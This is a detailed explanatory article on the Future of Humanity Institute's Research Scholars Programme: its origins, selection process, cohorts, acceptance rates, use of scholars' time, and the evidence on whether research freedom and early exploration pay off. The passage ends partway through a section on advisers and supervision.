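# The Research Scholars Programme of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute: how it worked, what it produced and what it shows about training researchers

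## What the programme was and why FHI created it

The Research Scholars Programme gave early-career researchers two-year positions at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Its first participants started in October 2018. FHI paid them a university salary and let them choose most of their work, on the understanding that they would choose with humanity's long-term future in mind.

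The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, to study big-picture questions about human civilisation. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides him. It grew after the success of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on the risks from machines far more capable than people, and had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. It closed on 16 April 2024. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* is the fullest account of its history. It was written by one of FHI's own researchers, Anders Sandberg (2024), who warns that the report is his perspective and neither unbiased nor complete.

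### The ideas FHI worked with

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A disaster that left survivors with no prospect of recovery would also count.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It starts from the premise that wellbeing counts the same whenever a person lives, which would make safeguarding future people as important as safeguarding present ones.

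Macrostrategy was FHI's name for the study of which present actions matter most for the long-term future. For example, in a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", published before FHI existed, Bostrom argued that if what matters is the total amount of value that ever exists, humanity should put avoiding catastrophe ahead of expanding quickly. The universe holds enormous resources that could support valuable lives, so each year in which nobody uses them looks like a loss, which seems a reason to hurry. But delay loses only a tiny fraction of a very long future, while a catastrophe that came first would lose all of it. FHI researchers called a point that upsets a plan in this way a crucial consideration, and Sandberg compares it to realising that one has been holding the map upside down.

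Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, made one of its early arguments, that health programmes in poor countries differ so much in cost-effectiveness that a donor who doesn't compare them could easily lose 99% of the good their money could do. FHI and the movement borrowed freely from each other. FHI took from effective altruism the habit of asking about the counterfactual (what would have happened anyway) when it chose research topics.

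Two of FHI's fields concerned artificial intelligence. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. FHI hired its first technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and they worked on problems such as how to build a system that people can safely interrupt. AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, institutions and policies that shape how AI is built and used. FHI set up a governance team under Allan Dafoe in 2017, because a technical solution would be of little use if developers racing one another had reasons not to adopt it.

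### Why FHI started the programme

None of these subjects sits inside one university department, and FHI had trouble finding people for them. Its vacancies attracted plenty of interest, but Sandberg recalls that he and his colleagues often felt the candidates were too focused on narrow topics and too uninterested in linking their research to other research. FHI wanted something closer to a generalist researcher, someone who chooses questions and methods across several disciplines instead of training in one. So it employed promising young people for two years and let them learn inside the institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training who had turned to decision-making under deep uncertainty, led the programme. The Oxford Martin School reported in *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* that a large new donation would help FHI to launch the programme.

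The diagnosis is an impression that Sandberg, who had shared it, recorded six years later. He gives no figures on applicants and describes no particular failed search. His report also contains evidence for a second explanation, though he does not connect the two. He complains that Oxford's rules made it impossible to hire people without a conventional academic background, by which he means that of a postdoctoral researcher from an elite university. He adds that in the early years outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, and FHI had to hire people whose output they would understand. A career that satisfies such a panel is usually a specialised one. FHI may have met so many narrow candidates partly because its ordinary posts were open to few others. If so, a programme that took people straight from a first degree was a way round the hiring rules as well as a form of training.

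Cotton-Barratt's own reasons went beyond staffing FHI. In *AMA*, an online question session he held in September 2020 (Cotton-Barratt, 2020), he said he had turned towards mentoring partly because he felt his earlier efforts with junior researchers had paid off, and partly because he saw a shortage of mentors across the research community. Asked whether effective altruism had too many would-be researchers and too few people to train them, he largely agreed, but he thought the movement lacked people who are decent at working out what to do among innumerable possibilities, rather than researchers as such. He saw research as a major use for such people, but far from the only one. When a questioner suggested that the skill was really about choosing strategies and interventions, he mostly agreed, but added that someone who has it also understands the reasons for a choice well enough to carry it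 out sensibly from day to day.

He acknowledged that he had started without a written theory of change, an explicit account of how the programme would lead to the good it was meant to do. He had one in his head, and part of it was confidence that something in this area would prove valuable and that FHI should try it and see. In defence of leaving it unwritten, he argued that a person's best explicit statement of a plan can be cruder than their real sense of it, and people then follow the cruder version. He also conceded that an explicit statement makes it easier for others to notice mistakes, and that his dislike of the drawbacks might lead him to avoid such statements too much. The lack of a written plan makes the programme harder to judge now, because FHI set no numerical target at the start.

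Cotton-Barratt said the programme would be a great success if, after ten years, scholars had used the free time it gave them to think seriously about possibilities and had then started a stream of major new projects. It would be a failure if they had done fairly good things but would have done more had they never joined. He was also thinking further ahead than many people who now work on AI. Offered a choice of horizons, he said the programme aimed mostly at the "next generation", roughly 40 years out, with about 15 years as a significant secondary target.

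### What FHI asked of scholars, and whom it wanted

FHI stated the programme's aim most exactly on its 2020 web page for applicants, *Research Scholars Programme*. The programme was meant to help people get better at choosing actions for their overall effects, including long-term ones, and to give them room to practise. Their work had to be "macrostrategy-driven", which FHI explained as informed by thinking about long-term consequences first. It did not have to be macrostrategy research, or research of any kind. A scholar could advise a government, write software, develop a curriculum, run workshops or set up a new institution.

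Despite this latitude, FHI expected every scholar to spend some time on research and told people with no interest in it that the programme would not suit them. It also hoped that scholars would form their own views on very large questions, such as what the future might look like in tens, thousands or billions of years, and which technologies were most likely to transform the world within decades. Finally, it hoped they would become better at working out valuable actions for the long-term future than they would have been without the programme. Papers and job titles are only indirect evidence of whether their judgement improved in this way.

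FHI aimed the programme at people who were unsure what to work on. They might have many ideas and not know which to pursue, or be drawn to several research areas. Some would want time to explore before committing to a doctoral or postdoctoral topic, or to find out whether research was the right way for them to contribute. FHI also welcomed people heading for policy, grant-making or community-building, because it thought understanding macrostrategy would help them there.

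FHI said that people who already knew what they wanted to work on in the long run, especially outside FHI's own fields, would probably do better to start at once among experts in that subject, for instance by taking a PhD. (In 2018 FHI had also begun to fund Oxford doctoral students whose work was close to its own, so for some people both routes led to FHI.) It also cautioned people who preferred detailed management or had a better offer against joining the programme.

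Choosing between the programme and a PhD was partly a question of which to do first. A questioner in Cotton-Barratt's session had hesitated to recommend the programme to life scientists, worrying that not having a traditional degree would hurt them in biosecurity (preventing dangerous outbreaks and the misuse of biology). Cotton-Barratt agreed that biosecurity seemed to put more weight on credentials than FHI's other fields and that this counted against the programme. But he did not think this settled the matter, because someone could join the programme first and do a PhD afterwards, with a thesis closer to what they had decided they cared about. For some people, he thought, it could also make sense to join after a PhD.

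### The contract

FHI described the programme as something between a research degree, a residency and a research fellowship. Legally it was a job. Scholars were employees of the university on contracts of two years, and in 2020 FHI offered these at two grades:

- Research scholar, for people without significant research experience. The typical applicant had finished, or was finishing, a first degree in a technical subject such as mathematics, biology or economics, though the grade was also open to people with a master's degree or a doctorate in progress.
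- Senior research scholar, for people with a PhD, or with a technical master's degree and further research experience.

FHI said the two roles were much alike in practice, so the division affected pay and entry more than daily life. Scholars had to live in the UK during the contract, and in normal times FHI expected them in the office about three days a week. It would consider part-time arrangements but ruled out fully remote ones.

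The only surviving advertisement that lists a salary is the Future of Humanity Institute's *Senior Research Scholar*. It offered a full-time, fixed-term post of 24 months at grade 7 of the university's pay scale (£32,236 to £36,609 a year), with visa support for applicants from abroad and a possible extension if funding allowed. The advertisement has no year on it, but FHI planned to notify longlisted applicants on "Friday 22nd February", and 2019 was the only year in which FHI was recruiting scholars and that date fell on a Friday.

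The duties in this advertisement look conventional compared with the 2020 web page. FHI asked senior scholars to develop research questions "within the specific context of existential risk and artificial intelligence strategy", publish in suitable venues, present at conferences and, if necessary, develop ideas for bringing in research income. The only sign of the freedom on offer is a clause under which scholars decide which activities matter most for their own development. FHI may have loosened its idea of the programme between 2019 and 2020, but it is at least as likely that a post in a philosophy faculty had to be described as a research post, whatever its holder went on to do.

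### The cohorts

FHI recruited in rounds and referred to the people from each round as a cohort.

- **2018.** In its launch notice the Future of Humanity Institute offered around six posts, likely to start in October.
- **October 2018.** The first cohort began, with nine scholars.
- **2019.** The Future of Humanity Institute advertised roughly six to ten posts for a 2019 cohort, and ten scholars joined.
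- **August 2020.** FHI opened another round for around eight posts, likely to start in spring 2021. In May the foundation Open Philanthropy had recommended two grants for hiring future scholars.
- **Autumn 2020.** The first scholars finished. FHI counted ten leavers in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars*, one more than had started in October 2018, so at least one of them must have joined later.

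The 2020 round was the programme's third, although the Future of Humanity Institute's website said it was hiring a "second cohort". Rose Hadshar, the programme's project manager, wrote that applications had opened for a third cohort in her post of 11 August 2020, *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*. FHI had already advertised and closed the 2019 round. In replies beneath the post, the programme's staff gave separate results for two earlier intakes, of nine and then ten people, and said they planned to take eight next. The two earlier intakes add up to 19, the total number of scholars given in the post.

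FHI later told prospective applicants to expect another round in 2021, but said the timing was more uncertain than usual, partly because of the pandemic. By then the Faculty of Philosophy had begun to restrict FHI's hiring.

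## How scholars were selected

In the 2020 round, applicants chose one of the programme's two grades, or both if they were unsure, and sent in a written application. Longlisted applicants did a trial task while FHI contacted their referees. Shortlisted applicants then had an interview, in person or remotely.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed applications at noon on 14 September and planned to notify longlisted applicants that week. It set a deadline of 28 September for the trial task and planned interviews for 6 to 8 October. If about 250 people applied, as in the previous round, the selection committee had only a few days to read at least 250,000 words of research statements, unless it started before the deadline.

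### The written application

The Future of Humanity Institute asked for a CV, a covering letter addressing the selection criteria, the names of two referees (preferably including an academic) and a research statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words. The statement had three parts:

- A list of concrete questions the applicant was curious about, in about 250 words. Ideally these had definite answers that the applicant didn't yet know but could imagine finding within months or years.
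- A list of concrete projects, in research or outside it, that might be valuable for the world, again in about 250 words.
- Two projects the applicant could pursue, in about 350 words each. For each one the applicant had to explain why it would be valuable, how they would go about it and what their biggest concerns were.

In its advertisement for senior scholars in the 2019 round, FHI asked for a simpler version, with three project ideas in no more than 1,200 words and the same explanations of value, method and concerns. The comparison is not exact, because the 2020 instructions covered both senior and junior applicants, and FHI may have asked junior applicants for something else in 2019.

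How the committee weighed the answers is not public, but it is fairly clear what each part could reveal. To explain why a project is valuable, an applicant has to say what would change if it succeeded. An account of the method helps a reader distinguish applicants who have thought about the first month of work from those who only have a topic. The request for concerns is the most unusual part, since job applicants normally play down the weaknesses of their ideas.

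The two lists gave the committee information that three finished proposals could not. The list of possible projects showed what the applicant had passed over, so the committee could consider whether the two developed projects were the right ones to develop. The programme was meant to make people better at choosing, and this list was about as close as a written form could get to showing how they chose. The list of questions was more a test of curiosity, and of whether an applicant could turn a broad interest into a question that someone could answer. FHI advised applicants to stick to questions that felt real to them, presumably because it did not want them to guess at its tastes.

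In both years FHI told applicants that joining would not commit them to any of the ideas they proposed. It also said that the ideas could be unpolished and that it would rather see ideas that differed from one another. It expected some scholars to pursue their proposals and others to work on something else. A binding plan would have made little sense in a programme for people who were unsure what to work on, because it would have forced them to decide before they arrived. It would probably also have made the proposals less informative, since someone who must follow a plan for two years has good reason to propose something safe. On the other hand, FHI could learn little from a non-binding proposal about whether the applicant would finish the work.

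### The trial task and the references

For senior applicants in 2019, the task was a short piece of analysis that FHI expected to take two to four hours. In 2020 FHI didn't specify a number of hours. Unlike research statements, set tasks let a committee compare several people's work on the same problem. Referees could describe how someone had worked over months or years, which a short test can't show. In 2019 FHI considered references when deciding whom to interview.

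The process could take an applicant much longer than the estimate for the task suggests. In *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous writer described applying for 20 positions in and around effective altruism without getting an offer. The programme rejected this person at the second of three stages, after a second work test, and the writer estimated that the application took 50 hours. Another application, which ended in a two-day work trial, took 32. These totals include lost productivity and time spent researching organisations and adapting personal statements, as well as the tests themselves. The dates suggest that this was the programme's first round, in 2018. If so, FHI set two tests then, where it later described one. This is one person's estimate, but a process anywhere near that long favours people who have the time for it.

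### What FHI looked for, and why it turned people down

FHI's 2020 selection criteria were mostly about temperament and habits of thought. The institute wanted sharp, curious people who might read papers in several disciplines for fun or explore a field in depth even when it seemed confusing or wrong. It also wanted them to pay attention to scope and long-term impact, and regarded habitual quantitative thinking as a powerful tool for this. It looked for engaged, proactive people who would try things without being paralysed by choice and act on problems they noticed.

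FHI expected most scholars to have a technical background but called this a soft requirement, and said that social scientists, historians and philosophers might all fit. Applicants didn't need a first-class degree, though FHI said their chances might be a bit lower without one. It counted breadth of ideas and approaches as an advantage, even when an applicant's two proposals fell within a single research area.

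The 2019 criteria for senior scholars were more conventional. FHI required a master's degree in a relevant technical field (its examples included political science and analytic philosophy) and experience of contributing to publications or presentations. It listed a doctorate and a strong publication record as desirable. FHI was asking for much of what ordinary academic posts require, although it had created the programme partly because ordinary academic hiring did not bring it the people it wanted.

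Hadshar, the programme's project manager, privately told an applicant which mistakes had led to the rejection of otherwise qualified people, and let the applicant post a summary. According to that summary, one mistake was describing the value of a research idea too narrowly, without discussing its long-term value. The other was appearing overconfident by neglecting likely obstacles and uncertainty.

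Both mistakes correspond to things FHI had explicitly asked about, the value of a project and the applicant's concerns. I expect a historian or a biologist could pass the overconfidence test without knowing anything about FHI.

Describing value broadly enough is different, because people learn to do it by reading longtermist work. A biologist who justified a vaccine project by the lives it would save in the next decade might have excellent judgement but not know that FHI wanted to hear about later centuries. Recruiters at the University of Glasgow noticed a similar problem when they asked doctoral applicants for ideas about a paper. Their *PGR Recruitment Pack* says the task probably favours people from places that had encouraged them to have opinions on papers.

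### How many people got in

By Hadshar's approximate figures, nine people started from about 150 applications in the first round (6%) and ten from about 250 in the second (4%). FHI planned eight places in the third round, which would have meant about 3% if applications had stayed at 250. For comparison, *Review of FHI’s Summer Research Fellowship 2020* reports 27 places for about 300 applicants to FHI's six-week summer programme (9%).

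These rates include only people who started. Cotton-Barratt said that a few others had received offers and declined, so the offer rates were a little higher. If two people had declined in each round, for example, the offer rates would have been about 7% and 5%.

FHI seems to have let the number of places depend partly on who applied. In the first round it took on more scholars than it had advertised for, and in the second it took on the maximum it had advertised. This suggests that the committee found at least as many people it wanted as it had planned to take, though a change in the budget could also explain the numbers.

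### Whether recruitment was insular

Effective altruism was a small community in 2018, and a programme run from inside it could easily have ended up hiring its organisers' acquaintances. When Cotton-Barratt described how the programme might fail, he gave an overly inward-looking community as one possible cause. He also thought effective altruism would be much worse if it cut itself off from the rest of intellectual life.

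FHI advertised on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, and through the university's ordinary recruitment system, where people with no connection to the forum could find the positions. About two weeks before the 2018 deadline, the LessWrong post *FHI Research Scholars Programme* (2018) said that FHI was still actively looking for applicants. It suggested that this might be the best opportunity for a good while for long-time readers who wanted to work directly on the problems discussed there. It included a blurb from Cotton-Barratt with sample questions, such as whether AI or biotechnology was more likely to transform the world within two decades, and how the existence of intelligent aliens would affect us. One reader replied that they expected an application to be a waste of time, and that organisations working on existential risk had rarely answered their messages.

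In 2020, Cotton-Barratt was asked how many scholars had come from cold applications. He recalled that nobody on the selection committee had known just under half of them before they applied. About half of the rest had spoken with him once, and usually with no one else on the committee. He said he was working from memory and had not checked carefully. If he meant all 19 scholars, that makes roughly nine strangers, five people he had spoken to once and five he knew better.

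Max Daniel, a scholar in the first cohort, had worked for an effective altruism organisation in Berlin since 2016, had been to several of the movement's conferences and thought of himself as moderately well networked. Yet he recalled that he had known none of his eight fellow scholars even moderately well. He had met two at events but exchanged no more than a few sentences one-on-one, had heard of two others, and had never heard of the remaining four. This pleasantly surprised him because he tended to think the movement was too insular. Daniel was one of the better-connected recruits. He had spoken with Cotton-Barratt three to five times before his interview and had once applied to an organisation run by another member of the committee.

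The two recollections are consistent, and they count against the crudest charge of favouritism, that FHI mostly hired friends. They don't show that strangers had an equal chance, because nobody has said how many of the applicants the committee knew. If it knew 40 of the roughly 400 people who applied in the first two rounds, it would have accepted about ten of those 40 (25%) and nine of the other 360 (2.5%). If it knew 200, the rates would have been almost the same, at 5% and 4.5%. Even a large gap would not prove favouritism, since people who already knew FHI may have been better prepared or better suited to the work.

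A scholar unknown to the committee could still have read effective altruism forums for years without meeting any of the movement's organisers, and the preference for applicants who discussed long-term value would have helped such a person. Daniel's memories cover only one cohort and his own acquaintances. The programme probably reached well beyond its organisers' personal networks, but how far it reached beyond people who already shared their outlook is unknown.

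FHI also offered up to eight doctoral scholarships for 2019–20 under the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, and the holders could take part in the Research Scholars Programme without going through its recruitment rounds.

### How well such methods predict performance

Psychologists measure the validity of a hiring method by the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores predict nothing, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. For years the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put work samples (tests in which applicants do a piece of the job) at 0.54 and structured interviews at 0.51. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers in a fixed way.

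Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that these figures were too high. Employers can only observe the performance of people they hired, who are more alike than the applicants were, and this makes a test look less predictive than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlations upwards, and Sackett and colleagues concluded that earlier reviews had often adjusted them too much. They estimated correlations of 0.42 for structured interviews, the highest of any method they compared, 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

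A modest correlation is more useful to an employer that hires only a small share of its applicants. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and an employer takes the top 5% of applicants on a test with a validity of 0.33, the average person it hires will perform better than about 75% of all applicants would have. With a validity of 0.42, the figure is about 81%. On these assumptions, FHI's method would have picked people who were, on average, clearly better than the typical applicant, but would also have turned away many who would have done just as well.

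The assumptions are much less certain to hold for FHI. The institute did not say whether its interviews were structured, and on Sackett and colleagues' figures, structure matters more than the choice between an interview and a work sample. The research on hiring also deals mainly with jobs that have known duties and performance that supervisors can rate, whereas scholars largely set their own duties. A few hours spent analysing an assigned question resembles part of research, but it can't show how someone will cope with months without one. The research statement comes closer to choosing projects, but applicants didn't have to commit to the projects they described. If most of a programme's value comes from one or two exceptional people, a selection method can raise the average quality of scholars and still miss them.

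In the *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective*, the organisers of an online fellowship for effective altruism groups at Yale, McGill and Northeastern at first recommended selecting fellows by their criteria. They withdrew the advice after finding that their selection process did not predict how engaged people later became. The analogy with FHI is weak, because engagement in a student programme is very different from the quality of someone's research.

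FHI would have struggled to run a similar check on itself. Cotton-Barratt said that its managers surveyed scholars, followed what they did next and compared them with some people who had nearly joined. He had no plans to publish the results, because the group was small and he wanted to protect people's privacy. The small numbers would also have limited any private analysis. With 19 scholars, an observed correlation of 0.33 between selection scores and later performance would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.68, so FHI could not have told whether its method was useless or extremely good.

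## How scholars chose projects and spent two years

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) left scholars largely free to divide their time between research, learning, applied work and "meta", meaning planning and reflection. They did not have to specialise. FHI said some scholars studied one set of related questions in depth, while others got more from trying many fields.

The categories were broad:

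- Research included papers and technical reports, but also working through a confusion until it cleared, or writing a good summary of an important area that lacked one.
- Learning meant reading, textbooks and courses, though scholars did much of it on the job, in the middle of a project.
- Applied work was useful activity away from desk research, such as giving talks, teaching, mentoring and managing projects.
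- Planning and reflection covered everything from getting past an immediate obstacle to reviewing a quarter's progress, thinking about a career and building good working habits.

FHI wanted scholars to get better at choosing projects, so spending a week comparing three possible projects was part of their work. Planning is rarely a recognised part of a research job, and a postdoctoral researcher who did the same might feel they had wasted the week.

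Under the Future of Humanity Institute's job description, senior scholars were to work 37.5 hours a week and manage their own research within guidelines from the programme's director and project manager. The scholars' own accounts suggest these guidelines were loose.

### The scholars' accounts

Most of those accounts come from Hadshar's August 2020 post, for which about 11 of the 19 scholars answered prompts about the programme. She dropped the prompts that had few responses or that she thought unhelpful, lightly edited some answers for clarity, and warned that the sample probably wasn't representative.

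Other reasons for caution are that Hadshar was inviting people to apply to the programme and that the scholars were answering someone who helped to run it. She published the answers without names, so several may come from the same person. The first cohort had not yet finished, so it was too early to say what the freedom had led to. Still, Hadshar asked about problems and dislikes as well as benefits, and some of the answers she published could easily have put applicants off.

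The scholars described very different working lives. One spent most of the time researching alone in Oxford's libraries or in the office, and the rest meeting collaborators and other researchers. Another mostly taught, presented and consulted at certain points in the academic year. A third travelled to the United States every few weeks for conferences and workshops in some quarters, and in others saw few people and mainly walked in Christ Church Meadow, thought and drew on whiteboards. One scholar wrote code and blog posts and organised projects instead of writing academic papers.

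Scholars' reasons for joining also varied. One wanted to work out a career plan, improve their health and find out what kinds of research they were good at. Another had led the research wing of an effective altruism organisation and wanted to do research in person, but didn't know in which area. FHI had undecided people like these two in mind. A third arrived with a fairly specific idea of what to work on and used the programme mainly as paid time for independent study rather than exploration.

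### Project cycles and the major project

In its 2018 launch notice, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) promised scholars training, support and latitude to explore. By August 2020, the support included two ways to organise their time. FHI ran optional project cycles four times a year, in which a scholar could pick one discrete research project and work on it for six weeks under a supervisor. In the second year, each scholar also chose a major project, which lasted three to six months and was supposed to produce something tangibly useful.

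Six-week cycles let scholars try a topic before committing to it. Someone unsure whether to work on biosecurity or AI governance could spend a cycle on a question from each and have evidence about both within three months. A bad choice took up only six weeks. The deadline also made scholars ask what they could finish in the time, which is a useful question for a beginner whose topic is far too broad.

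The table uses a hypothetical calendar to show how many weeks these devices would leave for everything else. The calendar assumes that a scholar takes six weeks of holiday a year, leaving 46 working weeks, and works full-time on one thing at a time. Four cycles take 24 weeks, and a major project takes about 13 weeks if it lasts three months or 26 if it lasts six. The table does not record how any scholar actually spent the two years.

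| | First year | Second year, three-month major project | Second year, six-month major project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project cycles | 46 | 33 | 20 |
| All four cycles | 22 | 9 | −4 |

A scholar who skipped every cycle would have had between 66 and 79 free weeks out of 92. One who took every cycle would have had 22 free weeks in the first year and very few in the second. A six-month major project would not have fit alongside all the cycles, so this scholar would have had to drop a cycle or use one to begin the project.

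FHI said it kept most of scholars' time free for their own projects. Four cycles would have left slightly less than half of the first year free, but scholars chose their cycle projects too, so these differed from their other projects mostly in deadlines and supervision. FHI thought people typically needed less structure as the programme went on. It was happy for them to make long visits to collaborators elsewhere, or to leave early for another opportunity.

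FHI kept changing the programme in consultation with scholars, and the first cohort may have begun under a different arrangement.

### The argument for exploring first

Cotton-Barratt argued for this freedom in Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* (2021). He had noticed that very few of FHI's academics had reached their current subjects by a straight academic path. He thought that if those subjects were important, there should be better ways to reach them.

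He argued that the ordinary path funnels people into established problems, which come with grants, supervisors and peers who can respect a good result. An important problem that nobody has taken up has none of these, and a young researcher who works on it waits longer for credit. So people avoid it, and it continues to lack support. A salary that doesn't depend on results in an established field lets someone be the first to work on such a problem.

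A researcher who changes fields early also gives up less than one who changes late, because each year in a field adds knowledge, contacts and publications that are less useful elsewhere. Carina Prunkl, a scholar in the first cohort with a PhD in the philosophy of physics, used her two years to move towards the ethics of AI. She told Times Higher Education that changing focus is hard, especially after a PhD.

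Simple arithmetic also supports exploring. If a career lasts 40 years and two years of exploration produce nothing of direct value, the remaining 38 need to be only about 5% more valuable to make up for it. If exploration gives someone a one in ten chance of finding work twice as valuable, and otherwise changes nothing, they end up on average with the equivalent of 41.8 years of their original work instead of 40. Anyone who believes, as many people at FHI did, that some projects do many times more good than others therefore has a strong reason to explore.

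But the calculation assumes that explorers can recognise better work when they find it. If they can't, they may leave a good direction for a worse one. It also compares the programme with no exploration at all, whereas doctoral students change topics and people learn from ordinary jobs. The comparison that matters is with what scholars would have done without the programme, and nobody has published a measure of that.

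Some of the magazine's readers were sceptical. One doubted that two years of "dreaming" would accomplish much, and recalled a famous scientist (evidently Einstein) who had a day job assessing inventions. That example only partly supports the objection, because working at the patent office also spared Einstein the pressure to publish on established problems. Another reader, a 61-year-old who had entered academia late, would have liked time to think but was too busy teaching. Cotton-Barratt called two years a relatively extreme version of the idea, and suggested that an engineering department might gain a lot from a week-long conference on ambitious possibilities.

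### What the freedom cost

Scholars liked the programme's freedom most, but they also found it the hardest part. In three of the five answers Hadshar printed about the best thing in the programme, scholars praised its freedom or open-endedness. One scholar valued being personally committed to every project they worked on. Hadshar also printed six answers about problems, four of which concerned the lack of structure or oversight, or the difficulty of managing oneself.

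The most detailed account came from a former mathematician who had expected to cope well. This scholar had written a master's thesis with barely any supervision and thought of it as self-directed research. Looking back, they saw that working in mathematics had left them much less to decide. Their supervisor had indicated the theorem to prove. Finding a proof was hard, but once they had one, they could tell whether it was valid. They also had years of experience and a community of peers to help them assess their work and choose between directions.

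Scholars at FHI had none of that. They could use any method from any discipline, but often had too little experience to know whether a paper they had found was good, whether their progress was reasonable, or whether they should change approach. These difficulties make each other worse. When a project stalls, the method may be wrong, the question may be a bad one, or the work may need another month. Someone estimating how a technology will affect the next century can't check the steps completed so far as a mathematician can, and may wait decades for the answer.

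A person in this position can easily drift, abandoning each project when it becomes difficult or continuing with a hopeless one because nothing forces them to stop. Even with 46 free weeks in the calendar, worthwhile distractions could fill a scholar's time. One scholar found it hard to protect time for projects when there were always interesting conversations, reading groups and colleagues' drafts to comment on. Another felt that there were too many talks, seminars and sessions, particularly in the first year, and that they had reduced productivity.

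Scholars could also drift out of touch with the outside world. One gave fewer talks and attended fewer effective altruism conferences than during two earlier years at another organisation, and concluded that scholars needed to be strongly self-motivated to seek out such contact if they were to thrive in the programme.

The freedom still suited some scholars. One called joining the best career decision they could have made at the time, because it let them establish themselves in a new field. Another said the programme had helped much more with personal growth and "soft skills" than with their career or their altruistic impact. That growth may pay off later, but a programme justified by its effects on the long-term future has to do more than make its scholars happier and more capable.

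### Evidence from other researchers

Economists have tested whether this kind of freedom produces better research, though in a very different group. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied American life scientists under two funding systems in *Incentives and Creativity* (a 2009 working paper, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, chooses people instead of projects and usually funds them for five years at a time. It is lenient at the first review and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, gives most of its grants for specific projects, typically for three to five years, and is less forgiving of failure.

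The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still had to rely on grants from NIH and elsewhere. Removing people with no good match in the other group left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. The study then gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of HHMI scientists, and compared how much each group's output changed.

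HHMI funding raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% in the field by 97%. The HHMI scientists also had about 35% more flops, papers that, allowing for the year of publication, did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. The flops are important evidence that the scientists took larger risks, because merely picking better scientists should have produced more successes but not more failures.

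The comparison can't rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people about to do something new. HHMI also provided generous budgets, and its scientists published no more papers per dollar than those with NIH grants. Even if the whole effect was real, the two groups' output was about the same for three years after appointment. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, long after a research scholar's contract would have ended.

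In Manso's model of innovation, the theory behind the study, encouraging exploration takes more than freedom. It also requires tolerating early failure, rewarding long-term success and giving timely feedback. FHI tolerated early failure, but a scholar could not count on a second contract as a reward for success, and had to find another job at the end whether or not a risky project had worked. HHMI kept funding scientists for two years after deciding not to renew them, which is as long as FHI's whole programme.

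Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, looked at what people do before their most successful periods. They collected the careers of 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists, and identified each person's hot streak, a run of unusually successful work, from auction prices, film ratings or citations. Software then grouped the works by style or topic. To measure variety, they calculated

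H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

where n is the number of works in a period and pᵢ is the share belonging to style or topic i. H is 0 if every work belongs to the same topic and 1 if each belongs to a different one. Six papers divided equally between two topics give about 0.39.

People's work was unusually varied before hot streaks and unusually uniform during them. When people explored and then focused, their chance of starting a hot streak was 19.2% above the baseline for scientists, 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for directors. For a scientist, a 10% chance would become about 12%. The chance was below the baseline when people explored without focusing afterwards or focused without exploring first.

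FHI's design followed a similar order, with short cycles on different questions and then one larger project. If the pattern reflects cause and effect, the later focus matters as much as the earlier exploration. A scholar who tried eight subjects and settled on none would probably have missed the benefit of that freedom. Three to six months on a major project is also a short period of focus, so much of the benefit would depend on what the scholar did after leaving.

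Liu and colleagues call the effect modest and stress that their evidence is correlational. They could include only people with careers long enough to analyse, which left out anyone who explored early, found nothing and gave up. The scientists in the HHMI study were even less like the typical research scholar. Some scholars had only just finished a first degree, while the HHMI scientists ran their own laboratories, had often published dozens of papers and knew their fields well enough to judge which risks were worth taking.

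Studies of people who change field have had mixed results. *Become a better you* (2021) reports that the further scientists moved from their earlier research, the more their citations per paper tended to rise. But it counts only scientists who kept publishing after the move, and some may have moved to fashionable fields where papers get more citations anyway.

Doctoral applicants are much closer to FHI's junior scholars, and the results for them are less encouraging. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who tried to switch discipline were at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to have exceptional publication or citation records. There was suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline removed about three quarters of the admissions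 disadvantage, so beginners who change field may depend heavily on knowing someone already in it. FHI's programme may have made changing discipline less risky, because a research scholar could test a new one for six weeks and leave, whereas a doctoral student who switches has already picked one.

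## Advice, supervision and the research community

Scholars who moved into a new field needed people who could tell them whether their work was any good and whether it was worth doing. The Future of Humanity Institute divided this job among a personal adviser, supervisors for particular projects and an advisory board, according to its page for applicants. In reply to a question on her post, Hadshar added the programme's own staff and coaching.

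| Who | When | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Personal adviser | Every two weeks | Discussing plans, feedback and support |
| Project supervisor | During a six-week project cycle and, by default, the major project | A particular piece of work |
| Advisory board, chosen by the scholar | Every quarter | Reviewing the scholar's progress overall |
| Programme director (Cotton-Barratt) | When a scholar wanted to talk | Difficulties such as choosing a topic or method |
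| Project manager (Hadshar, and from autumn 2020 Max Daniel) | When a scholar wanted to talk | The same difficulties, and running the programme |
| Coaches and other outside helpers | By arrangement | Support that FHI's staff did not give themselves |

### Advice, supervision and management

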